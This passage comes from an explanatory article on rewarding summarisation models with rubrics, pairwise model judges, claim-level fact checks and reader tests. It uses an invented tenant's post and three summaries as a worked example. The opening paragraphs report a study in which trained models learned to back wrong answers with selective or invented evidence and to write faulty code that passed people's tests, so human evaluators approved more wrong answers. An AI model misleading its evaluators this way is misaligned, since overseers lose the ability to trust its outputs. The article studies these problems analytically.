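In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. Wen and colleagues found that, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests that people wrote.

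This differs from the over-optimisation in the 2020 experiments, where the reward model gave high scores to summaries that any labeler would reject. Here the outputs also persuaded people, so people judging the finished model would not have noticed the problem. The researchers found it only because they had correct answers to compare with, and a text with many valid summaries has no single correct answer.

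The time limit probably mattered. To read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, people would have to read well over 1,000 words a minute, so most had to rely on the model's argument. With more time, they might have caught more of the mistakes. The models were also small, and they had to argue for an answer, which leaves more room for persuasion than writing a summary does.

The 2020 labelers were in a better position because they could read the whole Reddit post before choosing. Anyone who reads the tenant's post can see that F gets the question wrong. Someone with ten minutes to compare two summaries of a 300-page report can judge which is clearer, but has to take most of the facts on trust.

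## Rubrics, fact checks and model judges

Researchers now often break the overall choice between two summaries into smaller questions and have language models answer them. A rubric is a written list of criteria for checking an output, and a model judge is a language model that compares or scores outputs in place of a person.

### Scoring with a rubric

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, using a separate rubric for each question. In the simplest version, the method has five steps:

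1. A language model reads the question and a reference answer, and writes a rubric with seven or eight criteria on average.
2. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. These labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
3. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
4. A model judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
5. A program computes the scores, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

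**Score = (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all criteria)**

Here is an invented rubric for the tenant's post, using the same weights:

| Criterion | Weight | V1 | V2 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boiler or heating has failed | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tenant asks about withholding rent | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The problem has lasted three weeks | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
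| The landlord has offered a reduction | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pitfall: avoids misstating the post | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.92** | **0.51** |

With a pass mark of 0.8, both valid summaries pass and the false one fails. V2 loses no points for writing "stop paying" instead of "withhold rent", because the judge matches meanings. The Pyramid method needed a second reference to separate V2 from F, while this rubric needs only one writer who thinks the tenant's question matters more than the landlord's offer.

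Gunjal and colleagues point out that checking a known answer is this method with a single criterion. For 17 times 24, the criterion is that the answer equals 408. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a known answer. Rubrics can also supplement an exact check, for example by penalising faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

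Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. In the rubric versions below, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
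| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |

HealthBench uses rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics. But in the main experiments, these models also did better than models trained on plain ratings in a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% in relative terms. Using the same general criteria for every question, such as "response is concise", worked less well. None of the tasks was summarisation.

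### Who sets the criteria and weights

The rubric for the tenant's post treats the landlord's offer as optional, but a housing adviser might call it essential and raise its weight from 0.3 to 1.0. V2, a valid summary, would then drop from 0.92 to 0.78 and fail. The rubric solves the problem of wording, but someone still has to decide which content a summary needs. If a model writes the rubric from a reference, as in the best results above, that decision comes largely from whoever wrote the reference. This does little harm for a factual question, such as whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, but it can make one writer's choice of content a requirement for every summary.

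Adding up the weights can also rank a misleading summary above an accurate one. The very short summary "Can I withhold rent?" is accurate and states the right question, so it gets 1.9 of the 3.9 points, or 0.49. F would mislead the reader but gets 0.51. Raising the pitfall's weight from 0.9 to 1.1 reverses the order, but nobody has a principled reason to choose one weight over the other.

Once someone has fixed a rubric's criteria and weights, its total score is a metric again. Unlike ROUGE, it gives credit for paraphrases, but the weights set in advance how much extra coverage makes up for a serious mistake. Stiennon and colleagues left that trade-off to their labelers.

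Gunjal and colleagues accept that fixed sums can be brittle. They got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and having it give an overall rating. This avoids choosing exact weights, but nobody can inspect how the judge weighs the criteria. The importance labels may not have mattered much, since a model trained without them scored 38.8% on HealthBench and one trained with them scored 37.2%.

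Criteria can also overlap. F loses 1.9 points for a single mistake because two criteria cover it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, looked for overlap in an existing collection of rubrics, most of which had at least seven criteria. When they removed a few criteria at random and retrained a judge, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points from about 95.7%, so many of the criteria evidently added little.

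### When every output passes, or every output loses

Rubric scores are useless for training if they don't separate one output from another. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *QUEST* when they trained models to search the web and write long reports with citations. At first, a judge marked each criterion as not satisfied (0), partly satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1). In about half of cases, the report's score was close to 1. Xie and colleagues suspect that the judge gave high scores because it had nothing to compare the report with.

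They then had a stronger model write a report on each topic, and asked the judge whether the report from the model in training won, tied or lost against it. The model in training was still much weaker and lost nearly every time, so its scores fell towards 0 and it again had little to learn from.

The final design keeps the comparison but also measures how far apart the two reports are. The judge reads both together and scores each from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A program combines these into a weighted total for each report, and then calculates:

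**Relative score = (new report's total) ÷ (new report's total + stronger model's total)**

If the new report's total is 0.72 and the stronger model's is 0.80, the relative score is 0.47. The program then converts this into one of five rewards:

| Relative score | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | 0 |

The new report in this example earns 0.5. To earn anything, a report needs about 74% of the stronger model's total, so a weak model can make progress without winning. The wide bands also stop small fluctuations in the judge's scores from affecting the reward. But a report that matches the stronger model's total earns the maximum, so this part of the reward doesn't reward exceeding it.

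The largest QUEST model scored 48.2 on DeepResearch Bench, a test of report writing, compared with 47.0 for OpenAI's DeepResearch. Part of this result may come from training to the benchmark's own standards, because the training rubrics use its four headings: instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight.

Xie and colleagues also tried training directly on pairs of reports with DPO, treating the report with the higher rubric score as the winner. Training was unstable and didn't improve the reports. They suggest that long reports differ in so many ways that a small difference in score may not reflect a real difference in quality.

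### Comparing one criterion at a time

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, wait until they have two outputs before choosing the criteria. They work at Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, and call their system OpenRS. It compares two outputs in four steps:

1. A model judge lists the differences in meaning between them.
2. It writes weighted criteria that address those differences, following a set of general principles.
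3. For each criterion, it gives a verdict from −2 (the first output is much worse) to 2 (much better).
4. A program takes the weighted average of the verdicts, and adds or subtracts points for rules it can check itself, such as a word limit.

V1 and F differ only in the tenant's question, so the criteria should all concern that question, and V1 should win clearly. The words F shares with V1 gave F a high ROUGE score, but they don't help it here. Between V1 and V2, mentioning the landlord's offer favours V1 and brevity favours V2. If the two criteria have equal weights and the verdicts are 1 and −1, the summaries tie at 0. The result still depends on the weights, but no longer on content that both summaries share.

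On four collections of paired outputs, OpenRS picked the better output 89.4% of the time on average, compared with 86.1% for a version that scored each output separately. Jia and colleagues then used OpenRS to train an in-house model, comparing each new output with another the model had written for the same request. The two should be fairly evenly matched, which avoids the constant losses in the QUEST experiment. The trained model averaged 71.3 over five benchmarks, compared with 69.4 when trained with separate rubric scores and 68.4 when trained with an ordinary reward model.

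More than two thirds of that gain over the reward model came from JudgeMark-v2, a test of how well a model judges writing, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The score fell by a point on one of the other four benchmarks.

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares more outputs at once. For each request, the model in training writes eight answers, and a judge compares all 28 pairs on each of three to five criteria. This produces a table of win rates, with a row for each answer and a column for each criterion. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the answers well and doesn't duplicate another criterion. The method combines these weights with the importance the rubric's writer gave each criterion.

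A plain average of the win rates would let a high score on one criterion cancel a low score on another. MatrixReward instead imagines two extra answers, an ideal one with the best win rate found on every criterion and a worst one with the lowest. It treats each answer as a point in space and calculates:

**Reward = (distance from the worst) ÷ (distance from the worst + distance from the ideal)**

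Suppose there are two equally weighted criteria, and the best and worst win rates on each are 1 and 0. An answer with win rates of 1 and 0.5 has the same average, 0.75, as an answer with 0.75 on both. The method gives the first a reward of 0.69 and the second 0.75, so the more balanced answer scores higher.

Shen and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each reward and averaged its scores on four tests of open-ended writing and answering:

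| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| MatrixReward | 63.02 |
| Best other method based on comparisons | 61.79 |
| MatrixReward with a weighted average instead of distances | 59.83 |
| Best method that scores answers separately | 56.09 |

The same judge model provided the training rewards and scored the final tests, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's preferences. The test format may also matter. MatrixReward beat the best separate-scoring method by 17 points on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers, but by only 2 on WritingBench, which scores them one at a time. Bansal and colleagues had similarly found that tests based on choosing between answers favour models trained on such choices.

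MatrixReward also needed far more judgements than separate scoring: 112 for each group of eight answers, compared with eight. A version that judged all the criteria together needed 28 and averaged 62.23.

A relative reward can also miss mistakes that all the outputs share. If all eight summaries said that the tenant wanted to pay extra rent, they would tie on that criterion and none would be penalized. Scoring each summary separately could catch the mistake if the judge noticed it.

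### How well model judges replace labelers

All these methods depend on the model judge. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models judge summaries that people had also rated. When a judge and the majority of raters each had to favour one of two summaries, they agreed 71.5% to 84.2% of the time, depending on the judge and the quality being judged. Labelers and researchers in the 2020 project agreed 77% of the time, though on different summaries. A model judge can therefore agree with people about as often as another person would. But a single judge has the same bias in every comparison, which pushes training in one direction.

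One such bias favours longer summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. At first the longer summary won 74% of the time. After the summarising models revised their work until nearly every summary was within 10% of a set length, the longer one won 57% of the time.

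Each model judge compared every pair of summaries in both orders. The most consistent judge changed its choice with the order on 24% of pairs, and the least consistent on up to 53%, about the rate expected from choosing at random. Judges usually favoured whichever summary appeared next to the article in the prompt, so moving the article from the top to the bottom could reverse the bias.

Letting the judge call a tie and having it write notes on each summary before comparing them together reduced contradictions by 44% to 65% when judges compared summaries on one quality at a time. But most verdicts were then ties, and the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. A tie is the right verdict for V1 and V2, but it would be a failure for V1 and F. The study had no human verdicts, so it can't show how many of the ties were correct.

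Even with both changes, judges were least consistent about informativeness, where a typical judge's verdicts conflicted on 43% of pairs, compared with 4% for fluency. Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that judges agreed with people most on informativeness. Their pairs often included one human summary and one model summary, which may have made differences in content easier to see. Zarei and colleagues compared model summaries of nearly equal length, which is closer to what a judge compares in training.

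Judges may also favour their own writing. Liu and colleagues normally left out each model's scores for its own summaries. On average, the other four models rated human summaries 0.49 points above Claude's on faithfulness. Including Claude's own scores reduced that lead to 0.26. Since Claude was one of five judges, it must have favoured its own summaries by about 1.15 points more than the others did. For the other models and qualities, the same calculation gives between 0.15 and 1 point.

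*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge might prefer its own text because the text is better. That explanation is unlikely here, because human raters also found the human summaries more faithful. Zarei and colleagues found no such bias in the one model they could test, so the bias may depend on the model.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, found that nine smaller models rarely preferred a human summary to one written by a model, even a model other than the judge. Most of the judges preferred the model's summary more strongly when it shared fewer words with the human one. This could reflect a bias towards the way models write or a difference in quality. The study had no human verdicts to separate the two, and about half the articles came from a news collection whose published summaries people also tend to rate poorly. Model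 judges don't always favour model writing, since the larger judges in Liu and colleagues' study preferred human summaries 70% to 95% of the time.

### Checking each claim

A fact check is narrower and tests only whether each statement in a summary is true. Liu and colleagues used four automatic methods, called FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact. The details differ, but each splits a summary into small claims, looks for evidence and has a model decide whether the evidence supports each claim. The score is roughly the share of claims that are supported.

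V1 makes four claims: the boiler is broken, it has been out for three weeks, the landlord offers ten percent off, and the tenant asks about withholding rent. The post supports all four, so V1 scores 1. F gets the last claim wrong and scores 0.75. V2 makes fewer claims but also scores 1, if the checker accepts that a broken boiler means no heat.

This method doesn't penalise V2 for being a different valid summary. But "A tenant has a problem with a boiler" also scores 1, because the method measures faithfulness but not coverage. Someone still has to judge whether the summary includes the right facts.

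The result also depends on what counts as evidence. Human summaries of scientific papers lost marks for background that wasn't in the papers. When Liu and colleagues also allowed evidence from the web, these summaries scored about as well as human summaries of other sources. With web evidence, though, a summary of the tenant's post could add a true statement about housing law that the tenant never made and still pass.

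In QUEST, Xie and colleagues combined a fact check with their rubric. A program collects each cited claim in a report and opens the page it cites, and a model decides whether the page supports the claim. The final reward is:

**Reward = 0.75 × rubric reward + 0.25 × rubric reward × share of citations supported**

A report with a rubric reward of 0.5 and support for 80% of its citations gets a total reward of 0.475. If the rubric reward is 0, the total is 0 however accurate the citations are, so the model gets no reward for true but irrelevant claims. But unsupported citations reduce the reward by at most a quarter, so a report with a high rubric score can still do well with poor citations.

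### Testing what a reader can do

Another approach tests whether a summary works for its reader. Someone reads only the summary, then answers questions or makes a decision, and an examiner who knows the source marks the result. For example, readers of V1 and V2 should be able to say correctly what the tenant wants to do about the rent, and readers of F should not. The examiner doesn't need a reference summary or the readers' preferences.

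Such tests can reveal problems in text that people approve of. Wen and colleagues checked people's judgments against known correct answers and found that training could increase approval of a model's answers while making people's judgments of them less accurate. The answers were arguments and programs, not summaries, but a summary could mislead its readers in the same way.

The examiner's questions also determine which content counts. If one question asks what the landlord offered, readers of V2 can't answer it. That question is fair if the summary is meant for a housing adviser, but not if it is meant for someone who only wants to know what kind of dispute this is. A test of use therefore works best when the summary has a definite purpose, because the purpose decides the questions. The test is also slow, since every candidate summary needs readers who haven't seen the source or another summary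 of it.

### What people still choose

OpenRS uses no trained reward model, but it still relies on human choices. Jia and colleagues started with principles written by experts. A program then tried adding, deleting and changing principles, and kept the versions that led to the judgments that best matched human choices on about 2,000 pairs of outputs. On one benchmark, this raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.7%. For specific fields, people also examine the system's mistakes and approve changes to the principles.

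This takes far fewer human choices than the 2020 project did. Jia and colleagues also compared OpenRS with a reward model trained on 26 million pairs. Both were built on the same small language model, and OpenRS averaged 82.6% to the reward model's 77.6%. Alibaba is a major developer, but these research experiments don't establish how it trains the models it releases.

In MatrixReward, a language model wrote the criteria after reading answers that another model had scored for quality. The judge was also a model, so no person chose between outputs during training.

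In *CDRRM*, Liu and colleagues derive rubrics from past choices. A model compares the chosen and rejected answers to a request and writes a few criteria that explain the difference. They keep a rubric only if a judge using it also picks the chosen answer. They then trained a model on 3,000 of these examples to write rubrics for new pairs.

This method can also copy the labelers' biases. If labelers chose a summary mainly because it was long, a rubric that rewards extra detail would pass the check and one that rewards brevity would fail. But a developer who reads the rubric can see the preference for detail and remove it, which is much harder with a reward model's single score.
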